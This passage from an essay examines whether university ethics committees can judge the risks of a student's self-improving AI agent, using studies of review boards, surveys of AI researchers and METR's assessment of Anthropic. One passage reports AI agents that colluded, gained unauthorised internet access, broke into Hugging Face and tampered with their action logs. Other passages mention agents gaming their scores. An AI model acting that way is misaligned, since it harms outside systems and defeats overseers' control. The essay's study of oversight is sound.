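| Protecting vulnerable participants | 55 | 48 (87%) | 7 (13%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 65 (79%) | 17 (21%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 39 (75%) | 13 (25%) |
| Monitoring data to keep participants safe | 59 | 27 (46%) | 32 (54%) |
| Comparing risk with benefit | 91 | 39 (43%) | 52 (57%) |
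| Selecting participants fairly | 52 | 21 (40%) | 31 (60%) |

Boards discussed informed consent, the seventh requirement, in 102 of the 104 reviews (98%), and in 92 they raised questions about it or asked for changes.

It is tempting to set the 98% for consent beside the 43% for comparing risk with benefit, but the two figures have different bases. The consent figure covers every review, while the other covers only reviews where the application had left a gap. A fairer comparison adds the applications that had already dealt with the matter on paper. For minimising risk, 22 applications were adequate and boards raised the matter in 65 more, which makes

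(22 + 65) / 104 = 84%

For comparing risk with benefit, 13 were adequate and boards raised it in 39 more:

(13 + 39) / 104 = 50%

Boards almost always addressed consent and addressed reducing risk most of the time, but in half of the reviews neither the application nor the discussion dealt properly with whether the benefits justified the risks. Lidz explained in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012) that in these reviews people had usually failed to consider the benefits alongside the risks because they took it for granted that research was a good thing. He also said that the discussions consistently impressed his team, and that boards "just sometimes don't cover everything".

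The counts record only whether a topic came up, so they cannot support the common complaint that boards spend most of their time on consent forms. A board might also have skipped a topic because its staff had already settled it with the researcher. Lidz's team interviewed staff about this work but thought the committee itself needed to assess these topics.

Of all the studies of members, this one comes closest to measuring whether they can find what is missing from an application, because the researchers first established what was missing and then listened for whether members raised it. But the test was easy in that everything missing was on a list of requirements that boards have to apply, and spotting it took no technical knowledge. The student's committee would have no such list to prompt a question about a hidden test set. The listed item closest to the question of what would stop the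 student's run early is safety monitoring, and boards failed to raise it in more than half of the reviews where the application had neglected it. These were medical boards nearly two decades ago, and today's may be more thorough. Still, if members overlook gaps they are required to check for, they are unlikely to be reliable at noticing those outside the regulations.

*Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use* reports interviews with researchers who work on AI in health. They also recalled committees concentrating on how a project would handle data. Only two mentioned a committee asking for information about the AI software. One interviewee said that committees were "quite happy" about the use of AI once the data were anonymous. These are applicants' recollections, and a committee may have considered the software without asking about it. The student's experiment uses no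 personal data, so a committee that concentrated on data handling would have very few questions about it.

### From medical models to agents

When these studies cover AI, it is nearly always medical AI. A typical medical system reads a scan or a patient's records and returns a score. A reviewer needs to ask where the data came from, whether the score is equally accurate for different groups of patients, and what doctors will do with it. The student's agent raises different questions, about outside code, access to other machines, a score that the agent can game, and a program that changes several times a day. A reviewer who is excellent at finding flaws in a diagnostic model may never have had to consider what an agent can reach through a package installer.

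*Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023), a literature review, found that lack of expertise on ethics committees was a significant concern. It also cites interviews in which most researchers agreed that committees had little specific knowledge of AI, but many thought this unimportant because their own work raised the same ethical issues as other research with large datasets. That view seems reasonable for a model trained on hospital records, where the main danger may be a breach of privacy, a risk committees have long experience with. It is much less convincing for an agent that could do damage without touching anyone's personal data.

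The medical focus could also make universities look less knowledgeable than they are. Oxford leaves some reviews to departmental committees, and a committee in a computing department might include several people who have built agents. None of these studies examined such a committee separately, and none reports asking members how they would check a sandbox, what they know about agents that game their scores, or when they would stop a run. The studies give good reason to doubt that a typical health committee could find the risks in the student's application, but they don't show how well a committee of computer scientists would do.

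### Borrowing the knowledge from outside

Defenders of committees can reply that members don't need to know all this themselves. Bruce Gordon, who chairs the boards at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, told Kusterbeck that a board with an expert on every topic would have 147 members. Review is "not a closed book test", he said. Members can read the literature before a meeting, and they can invite a consultant who explains the science but does not vote. When Gordon inspects other boards for accrediting agencies, he asks how they would review a trial in paediatric neuro-ophthalmology, a specialty that hardly any board has among its members. He hopes they will say they would bring in a consultant.

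Gordon adds that the review process is the same for any subject. During the Ebola epidemic, his university set up a rapid response board because it expected emergency research to need a new kind of review, but found that reviewing it was not fundamentally different from reviewing intensive care research. The example is fair, but it depends on the members already knowing about intensive care. The student's experiment is probably most similar to computer security tests, and a medical board is unlikely to have reviewed many of them.

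American ethics boards have been allowed to consult outside experts since the Surgeon General's policy of 1966, from which the boards developed (Serpico, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2022, *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*). Serpico and colleagues looked for research on this practice but found no published study that was mainly about it.

Serpico and colleagues then ran a national survey of American boards and found that 55.4% of respondents came from institutions whose boards used outside experts. Of those, 95% did so less than once a month. The most common reason, given by 69.6%, was a need for scientific expertise that no current member had. Of those who had used experts, 91.5% said the overall effect on review was positive.

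These figures are encouraging, but only 18.4% of those contacted replied. The share of everyone contacted who confirmed that their board used outside experts was therefore

0.184 × 0.554 = 0.102

or about 10%. If every board that stayed silent also used them, the true share would be about 92%, and if none did, it would be 10%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot tell us where between them the truth lies. The praise for consultants comes from the boards that chose to invite them, and being glad of advice is different from making a better decision. Tumilty and colleagues likewise report that boards found outside experts helpful, and that little is known about how often they use them. None of this work compares the risks that a board finds with and without a consultant.

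The general claim that committees cope well with fields their members barely know has also had little testing. Australian committees, for example, were already reviewing growing numbers of genomic studies before any study measured even their members' confidence in doing so. The first was a survey by Pysar, Wallingford and colleagues (2021), *Australian human research ethics committee members' confidence in reviewing genomic research applications*.

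Using consultants also takes time. The Tanzanian committees often relied on outside reviewers, and secretariat staff described backlogs when reviewers were unavailable. Gordon accepts that a small board reviewing ten studies a year might not know whom to ask. A university with a computing department should find this easier, and Jackson suggests recruiting computer scientists on campus to review particular studies. However, they might be the applicant's colleagues, which could create a conflict of interest.

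A committee's harder problem is realising that it needs help. Vanessa McCaffery, who administers Cornell University's board, said in Report on Research Compliance (2024): "Part of my job is to realize what I don't know." Any committee would probably notice the need if an application had "self-improving agent" in its title, but might miss it if the same experiment were called "automated optimisation of research software".

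Even an alert committee could consult the wrong expert. In the survey by Serpico and colleagues, 83.3% of those who used outside experts reported approaching someone the board already knew, which was the most common method. A health board's contacts in AI probably work on medical images or patient records. They would understand the student's vocabulary, but they might know no more than the members do about containing an agent. Cornell's arrangement looks more promising for that purpose, because its chief information security officer regularly attends board meetings. A security specialist is well placed to check a sandbox but might not think to ask whether the agent can game its score, so the student's committee could need two advisers.

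Some universities have a partly routine process for deciding when to consult an AI expert. Chuan Huang, who reviews AI studies for Emory University's board, describes its system in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (2026), which gives his own perspective rather than official policy. Applicants complete a form about their use of AI, and advanced systems go through a special screening, which includes a question about whether the model keeps changing during the study. An expert reviewer joins if a study raises serious concerns specific to AI, but the board still makes the decision. Huang would call in an expert if, for example, an AI could act autonomously in ways that might affect participants, expose health information or escape meaningful human oversight.

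The student's agent changes itself and acts without supervision for long periods, so it seems to qualify. But Huang also explains that a problem with AI concerns the board only when it affects human subjects and could change what the board requires. Damage to a stranger's server would not meet that test. The agent would concern the board if, for example, the shared cluster also held another group's patient records. A good system for finding expertise can therefore still leave out the downstream harms that the student's committee would most need help judging.

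The committee's questions to its consultant also matter, since British referees, for example, advise on the points put to them. If the committee asks "Is this sandbox adequate?", the consultant helps it check a precaution the student has proposed. To find risks the student has missed, the committee has to ask a more open question, such as "What could go wrong here that the student has not mentioned?" This requires no extra resources, and the members don't have to guess the answer in advance.

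A committee without a suitable adviser may still do some good by being cautious. Gordon says that boards are more conservative about new technologies because they don't yet understand the risks, and that they tend to ask for precautions such as extra monitoring. The student's committee could insist on no internet connection, a daily inspection and a firm time limit without knowing any machine learning. These conditions would remove much of the danger to outside servers during the run if they were properly enforced, but they would do little about a hidden flaw in the version that the student publishes afterwards.

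This kind of caution can also be misdirected. Some participants in the Oxford workshop feared that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk, even those where AI played only a small part. AI researchers interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* described review boards that were overly cautious and created barriers without improving safety. Applicants have an interest in making this complaint, but it is plausible. A committee that cannot tell which precautions matter might make the student rewrite the data storage plan without restricting the agent's internet access.

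## How far machine learning specialists agree about the risk

Adding one or two machine learning specialists to a committee could nearly settle its decision if specialists broadly agreed about the risks of self-improving agents. If they disagree, the decision will depend on which specialists the committee asked.

Most of the evidence about specialists' views concerns whether automating AI research at large companies could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Hardly any concerns whether a student's sandbox will contain the AI inside it. Specialists could easily agree about that while disagreeing about the larger risks.

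### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) gives the most detailed account. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews covered AI systems that contribute meaningfully to building the most advanced models, and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better and better successors at an increasing pace, until the process can continue without people.

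Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that this automation would amplify every other risk. In 17, interviewees worried that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Fewer worried about the concentration of power or people losing their jobs and relevance.

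Sixteen transcripts also contain scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as limits on computing power or data, though only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Since 20 of the 25 participants ranked the risk among the most serious, at least 11 must have both done so and doubted that growth would be explosive. It is reasonable to hold both views, because an unlikely risk can still be worth worrying about. A committee would therefore learn little by asking a specialist only whether they were "concerned" about self-improvement.

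The figure of 20 out of 25 does not mean that 80% of machine learning specialists share this concern. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only 14% took part, and the sample was not random. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through related conference workshops, and ten through professional connections and other participants' recommendations. They also looked for critics and asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but nearly everyone they reached already had some interest in the subject. One doctoral student in the sample doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem.

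The counts are also less exact than they look. The first author alone devised the categories and sorted the transcripts into them, so there is no kappa or other measure of whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Claude, Anthropic's language model, classified the anonymised transcripts for the charts of participants' positions. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies increasingly to keep their best research systems for internal use. In the results section, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this, and six gave more complicated answers. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap shows how much a count can depend on how answers are sorted.

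### University and company researchers

Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. The division was not strict, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

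A university will probably look for an adviser on its own campus, among the more sceptical group. Social pressure may explain some of that scepticism. One academic told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises these scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". An adviser who shared that attitude might tell the committee that the student's project was ordinary program optimisation with a fashionable name. The adviser could be right that the project will not cause an intelligence explosion and still fail to ask what the agent can reach over the internet.

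The obvious reply is that company researchers have reasons to exaggerate. Sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies answer to investors, who reward big promises. Company participants themselves mentioned that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. Their confidence may therefore be partly a cause of where they work rather than a result of what they have seen there. (University specialists can have financial ties to these companies as well.)

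The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), thinks this reply is only partly right. He accepts that people should be sceptical of companies' claims, especially before a large sale of shares, but wonders whether any company would choose to advertise its product by stressing how much damage it could do. Both company researchers and outsiders have a reason to be wrong, but company researchers have better information because they work with models that outsiders have never used.

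A university could ask one adviser from each group, which would at least show the committee where the advisers disagree. The committee members would then have to decide between them, despite knowing less than either.

The division may also have narrowed since the interviews. Conitzer recalls a 2017 meeting where industry researchers, academics and futurists were easy to tell apart, and the academics avoided speculation. He now finds it much harder to sort people into these groups, because AI can already do so much that little speculation is needed. This is one person's impression, but he counted himself among the cautious academics.

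### What has changed since the interviews

The people interviewed in the summer of 2025 were mostly making forecasts, but AI systems have since taken over a large part of the work in question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

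METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, then examined how much this was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

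According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 than 2. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but did not measure this.

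These findings count against anyone who thought in 2025 that AI would contribute little to AI research for many years. Some specialists who take the risk very seriously also underestimated the speedup. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who is himself among the most worried, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But most of the sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that progress would become explosive, and a doubling at one company does not show whether it will.

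A university reviewer could not check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers go faster. After a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, declined in a letter of 4 December to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A university ethics committee is unlikely to obtain evidence that a parliamentary committee was refused.

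A reviewer would therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but this is only modest reassurance. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that the report came out shortly before Anthropic was due to go public. However, Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. In May, METR (2026) also published a review which found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

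Even specialists with full access to the evidence do not fully agree. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

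The numbers behind this disagreement were very close. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic publicly reported that its research had "not yet" accelerated by a factor of two. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Two groups of specialists with the same data could therefore agree almost exactly on the measurement and still describe it differently.

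### No agreed threshold

Anthropic and METR had a number to argue about, but the student's committee would not. There are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit, started a project in August to help develop such signals, with a grant of $875,000.

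Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as recursive self-improvement. Krystal Jackson, who leads the institute's project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish it from routine AI development. A committee could reasonably call the student's experiment either recursive self-improvement or elaborate software tuning. The agent rewrites its own code and each version produces the next, but the underlying language model never changes, so the improvement may soon run out.

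Field and colleagues asked their participants about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. The participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. It would be hard to check that companies were obeying them. A limit could be set so early that it blocks useful work, or too late to be useful. A limit precise enough to measure, such as a benchmark score, may no longer track the danger people care about.

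One existing proposal sets a limit that is too vague to apply. A statement from a meeting of AI scientists in Beijing, which the interviewers put to some participants, says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This could mean that the student's committee approves everything the agent does when it approves the two-week run, which would permit almost anything a committee has signed. It could also mean that a person must approve every rewrite, about 80 of them at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, which would end the experiment in its present form.

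Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting, to fixed limits. A committee could adopt a similar rule without waiting for the field to agree on a threshold. It could require the student to report any attempt by the agent to reach a blocked address or alter its own scoring, and to pause the run until someone had investigated.

Conitzer saw how hard it is to agree on conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement when he joined a working group asked to list them. The group met in October 2026 at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. One member could not imagine a reasonable list and withdrew, and the others filled a spreadsheet over two sessions. Some conditions were practical, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, and some were enormous, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good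 for humanity. Another, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

He attributes the spread to the different futures people had in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, very good at hacking and mathematics but mostly confined to computers. Others imagined AI that ran factories and robots, or AI whose reasoning people could no longer follow at all. Better computer security is a sensible condition for the mildest of these futures but would do little in the most extreme. The group was small and everyone in it was sceptical about going ahead, so it cannot represent the whole field. But if people who share a concern differ this much, a more varied group is unlikely to agree more.

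Chan and colleagues come closest to a mathematical threshold. They call the quality of AI software A and the amount of research effort E, and model the rate of improvement as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where λ reflects how much extra effort helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much effort. E then rises in step with A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

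A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and gradually fades if r is below 1.

Averaging published estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality would then make growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times faster, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the 90% intervals for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so the data are not enough to firmly establish whether the process would speed up or fade. Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true value could be higher or lower, and they leave shortages of computing power and data out of this calculation.

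The paper has 22 authors, including academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. These university and company researchers agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They set no threshold for an explosion and leave a precise definition to future work.

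None of this would help the student's committee much, because nobody could estimate r from an application form and the model describes a whole industry with millions of automated researchers. AI companies' safety policies have a similar focus. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper on such policies, quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk, which is that models could accelerate AI progress and so lead to the unsafe spread of other powerful models. A doctoral project on a shared cluster could fall far short of that description and still damage somebody's server.

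The online critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* tries to make the threshold more concrete. It argues that outside bodies should decide when a model has crossed the line, and tentatively ties the line to the work of writing a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept. The firmness of that standard depends partly on how consistently NeurIPS accepts papers, which the conference has tested twice.

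### Two panels, the same papers

In 2014 the conference's organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate panels of reviewers, neither of which knew the other's decision. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, reports that the panels disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. When the conference repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers, the panels disagreed about 203, or 23%, as Beygelzimer and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

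Those rates look moderate partly because most submissions are rejected, so the two panels would often agree by chance. In both years, one panel rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 results give a kappa of about 0.33, close to the 0.29 for the three English ethics committees, although the two kinds of decision are too different for a close comparison. Reviewers who all work in machine learning do not seem to agree much more about papers than ethics committees do about medical studies.

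Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 papers several years later and found that reviewers' scores predicted how often other researchers went on to cite the rejected papers, but not the accepted ones. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

### Judging quality and judging danger

These figures don't apply directly to an ethics committee, because judging whether research is good differs from judging whether it is dangerous.

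A conference has limited space and has to rank papers, many of which are about equally good. Reviewers also care about different things, such as originality or careful experiments, and no fact would show that one of them was wrong. The danger in the student's experiment depends partly on facts, such as whether the network settings block the open internet. Two competent specialists who test the settings should get the same answer. Specialists may therefore agree more about this kind of danger than about the quality of papers.

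Specialists already seem to agree that AI agents can escape their limits. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents computer security tests to complete separately. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The student's agents would not be working on hacking tasks, as these were, but a specialist can see why the student's internet connection matters without believing in an intelligence explosion. Conitzer calls the security risk from today's AI undeniable, though he finds the direct evidence on recursive self-improvement much thinner.

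Danger is harder to judge than quality, partly because specialists get less feedback on their decisions. Reviewers of papers can learn from what happens later, as Cortes and Lawrence did by counting citations. Serious accidents are rare, so a specialist who approves ten risky experiments will probably see nothing go wrong and may become more confident for no good reason. Mistakes about danger are also harder to reverse. Researchers can submit a wrongly rejected paper elsewhere, but nobody can reliably recall a flawed agent once other people have copied it.

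Good research can also be more dangerous than bad research. If the student's method works very well, the final version of the agent may be able to do things nobody planned for, whereas a method that hardly works would leave the agent about as capable as it was at the start. A specialist used to judging quality might see a clever design and a strong expected result as reasons to approve the experiment, when they are also reasons to ask for better containment.

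A conference combines its reviewers' opinions into one decision, so disagreement among them makes the result less reliable. A committee looking for hazards can instead ask its specialists for objections, and one good objection is enough even if nobody else thought of it. If each specialist independently has an even chance of noticing that a student's project has no hidden test set, one would miss it half the time, two would both miss it a quarter of the time, and three would all miss it an eighth of the time. This holds even if they disagree completely about the future of AI.

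The gain will be smaller if the specialists think alike, as three colleagues from one laboratory might. It disappears if the committee puts their objections to a vote, because the two who missed a hazard would outvote the one who noticed it. The student should have to answer each objection, and someone with the right knowledge should check the answer. The committee would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable, and more specialists may only bring more opinions about that.

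## What computing researchers say about ethics review

Researchers who have applied to an ethics committee can describe things its members cannot, such as what the application left out and whether anyone noticed. Security researchers' accounts are the most useful here because their work involves scanning networks, attacking systems and publishing weaknesses, which can harm outsiders even when an experiment has no participants. The doctoral student's agent could cause the same kind of harm.

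For *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers.

### What security papers report

Of the 1,154 papers, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Most of these offered theory, better system designs or ways of finding vulnerabilities, without studying people or reporting a particular flaw, so leaving ethics out was not always neglect. But a paper on a self-improving agent would look much like these, so omitting ethics from it would follow the custom of the field.

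Of the 116 papers that studied people, 99 (85%) mentioned approval or some other review by a board, compared with 52 (5%) of the other 1,038 papers. In nine papers, the researchers said they had wanted a board's approval but had no board to ask.

Security researchers also protect outsiders by telling the makers of a flawed product about the flaw before publishing it. The study found 257 papers that mentioned such disclosure. It works when the researcher knows whose product is flawed. The student could not warn the owner of a server that the agent might reach, because nobody knows in advance which server that would be. One interviewee described the same difficulty in network research, where a researcher who interferes with a network cannot tell who is using it.

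These counts cover one year of published work, so they miss any study that researchers abandoned on ethical grounds. The share of papers with no discussion of ethics has probably fallen since then, because USENIX Security, the largest of the four conferences, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026).

### How often other computing researchers meet a committee

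For *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) searched papers on language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, for phrases such as "review board" and "ethics committee". Fewer than 0.8% of the papers published between 2006 and 2020 had sought approval, and fewer than 1.3% of those published since 2016.

They also read 58 of the papers to see what the approval was for, and found it was mostly for collecting data from people or having people label it. Only one paper reported seeking approval for a whole system, a platform for parents and researchers called BabyCloud. A self-improving agent is also a whole system, so language researchers have almost no experience of taking something like it to a committee.

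Many language-processing papers involve no participants, so a low figure is unsurprising. But *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021) argues that 0.8% is too low, because more than 1% of the field's papers clearly come from American institutions and involve collecting data.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, compared only psychology and machine learning papers that used online crowdworkers, people paid small sums to produce or judge data. The psychology papers usually reported review by an ethics board, while papers at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR rarely did. Part of the reason is that psychologists mostly study the workers' behaviour, while AI researchers mostly ask workers to rate a model's output. But even among papers that studied behaviour, 73% of those in psychology reported review, compared with ten of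 22 at NeurIPS and none of nine at ICLR.

The NeurIPS figures also show that a conference can change what papers report by asking about it. None of its 61 papers involving crowdworkers from 2018 and 2019 mentioned an ethics board. In 2020 the conference began to require a statement about each paper's wider effects, and 18% of that year's crowdworker papers mentioned a board. In 2021 it introduced a checklist with questions about workers' pay and board approval. The share of papers that reported pay rose from 12% to 54%, while the share that mentioned a board rose only from 18% to 19%. One likely reason is that on the day of the deadline authors can still look up what they paid, but it is too late to ask a committee for approval.

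Counting the papers that report ethics approval may also miss many reviews that took place. Liebel and Chakraborty (2021), in *Ethical Issues in Empirical Studies using Student Subjects*, examined 372 software engineering papers that used students as subjects, published between 2010 and early 2019. Only 22, or 6%, reported approval. They then surveyed authors from this sample. Of the 100 who replied, 43% said they needed ethics approval for such studies, 17% needed none but had compulsory rules to follow, and 39% had neither requirement.

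If 43% of the papers had needed and obtained approval, that would be about 160 papers, seven times as many as reported it. The comparison is rough, because only 21% of the authors replied and rules may have tightened since 2010. Still, it casts doubt on Santy and colleagues' assumption that researchers who went through the approval process would almost always mention it.

The need for approval also depended on the country. Eleven of the 13 respondents in the United States needed it, while nine of the 11 in Germany did not. All of them ran experiments on students, and 63% had recruited their own students. If many universities do not require approval for experiments on students, they are unlikely to require it for work on a program that rewrites itself.

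| Papers counted | Published | Reported review or approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, with human subjects | 2024 | 85% (99 of 116) | Sri Ramulu and colleagues |
| Psychology, using crowdworkers | 2021 | 72% (193 of 268) | Hawkins and Mittelstadt |
| Human-computer interaction (CHI), using crowdworkers | 2022 | 42% (28 of 66) | Hawkins and Mittelstadt |
| Machine learning (NeurIPS), using crowdworkers | 2018–2021 | 10% (15 of 143) | Hawkins and Mittelstadt |
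| Software engineering, using students | 2010–early 2019 | 6% (22 of 372) | Liebel and Chakraborty |
| Machine learning (ICLR), using crowdworkers | 2018–2022 | 5% (6 of 128) | Hawkins and Mittelstadt |
| Security, without human subjects | 2024 | 5% (52 of 1,038) | Sri Ramulu and colleagues |
| Language processing, all papers | 2006–2020 | under 0.8% | Santy and colleagues |

The student's experiment had no human subjects, like some of the security papers. Most computing researchers who do that kind of work have probably never dealt with an ethics committee about it, so the field's opinions of committees come largely from people who study users, or from hearsay.

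Researchers who use social media posts and other online data are in between, because their data come from people who never agreed to be studied. Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab surveyed 263 of them, from computer science, information science and the social sciences, for *Beyond the Belmont Principles* (2016). Shilton's *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research* (2021) draws on that survey and on separate interviews to describe ethical problems that push at the boundaries of existing guidance. PERVADE's *Data Ethics Regulators*, a University of Maryland project on the staff of American boards, notes that boards have also struggled to define when such research falls under them.

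### What the interviewees said

Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 people, from doctoral students to professors, including some industry researchers. Many had reviewed papers, and some had served on the ethics committees that security conferences now run. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average.

Many of the researchers interviewed had dealt with a review board. They reported that most boards lack the expertise to advise on technical designs, and that boards usually do not review technical studies in detail. A board may rule that a study has no human subjects, as one did for an experiment on the Linux kernel that later caused an outcry. One interviewee said approval shows that a study complies with the federal rules but does not mean that other security researchers would consider it ethical.

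Another interviewee put some of the responsibility on applicants, saying that researchers have to explain to a board why it might need to care, but some provide as little information as possible to get an easy approval. If a student writes only "internet access for installing packages", the committee can't tell from that whether the student is withholding information or never thought about what else the connection reaches.

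Ethics boards were the most common prompt for researchers to consider ethics, but interviewees rarely credited them with making anyone think deeply. Deeper thinking happened mostly in conversations with co-authors and colleagues, often before there was anything to submit. One interviewee redesigned a network measurement study because even a standard scan could crash some old equipment. A committee without a network specialist would probably not have known about that risk. Another interviewee gave up the idea of replicating sophisticated cyberattacks, partly because there was no acceptable way to do it on a university network.

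The interviewees also found boards slow. One said that three-month waits were common. The same person said that boards sometimes recommend improvements or ask about things the researchers had not considered, and that this pushes researchers towards more ethical thinking. Others found it reassuring to share responsibility for a decision. Some researchers outside the United States, and some in companies, had no board. One company team got a review only because it was working with a university.

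Many interviewees supported a field-wide body that researchers could consult while designing a study. Conference reviewers see the work only after it is done, when any harm may already have happened. Nobody knew who would staff or pay for such a body. Its supporters wanted more advice before an experiment, so their complaints about boards did not come only from a wish to avoid oversight.

Specialist reviewers have some of the same weaknesses as university committees. One interviewee doubted that a reviewer can ever determine whether research was done ethically, rather than just whether the authors wrote about it well. Another found the conference ethics committees helpful but said their members do not always know enough about the papers they receive. Most interviewees judged ethical questions by instinct and experience rather than by a common standard. One described reviewers who insisted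 that ethics is clear-cut but thought it wrong to attack an American company's firewall and right to breach China's national one.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional network, and everyone had agreed to talk about ethics, so the participants probably care about it more than most. They came from the United States, Japan and four European countries. Researchers in India, Russia and several other places did not respond to invitations. Two coders agreed closely on a sample of six interviews, which makes the categories fairly dependable. But the results mostly attribute opinions to "many" or "some" participants, so they show which complaints exist but not how common each one is, even among the 24 interviewees. The interviews were about security research in general, and none of the published findings concern agents that modify themselves.

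### A survey about review before publication

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) asked machine learning researchers the more general question of whether they want review at all. Its team, a different group from the builders of the Darwin Gödel Machine, contacted 3,030 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in September and October 2019. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

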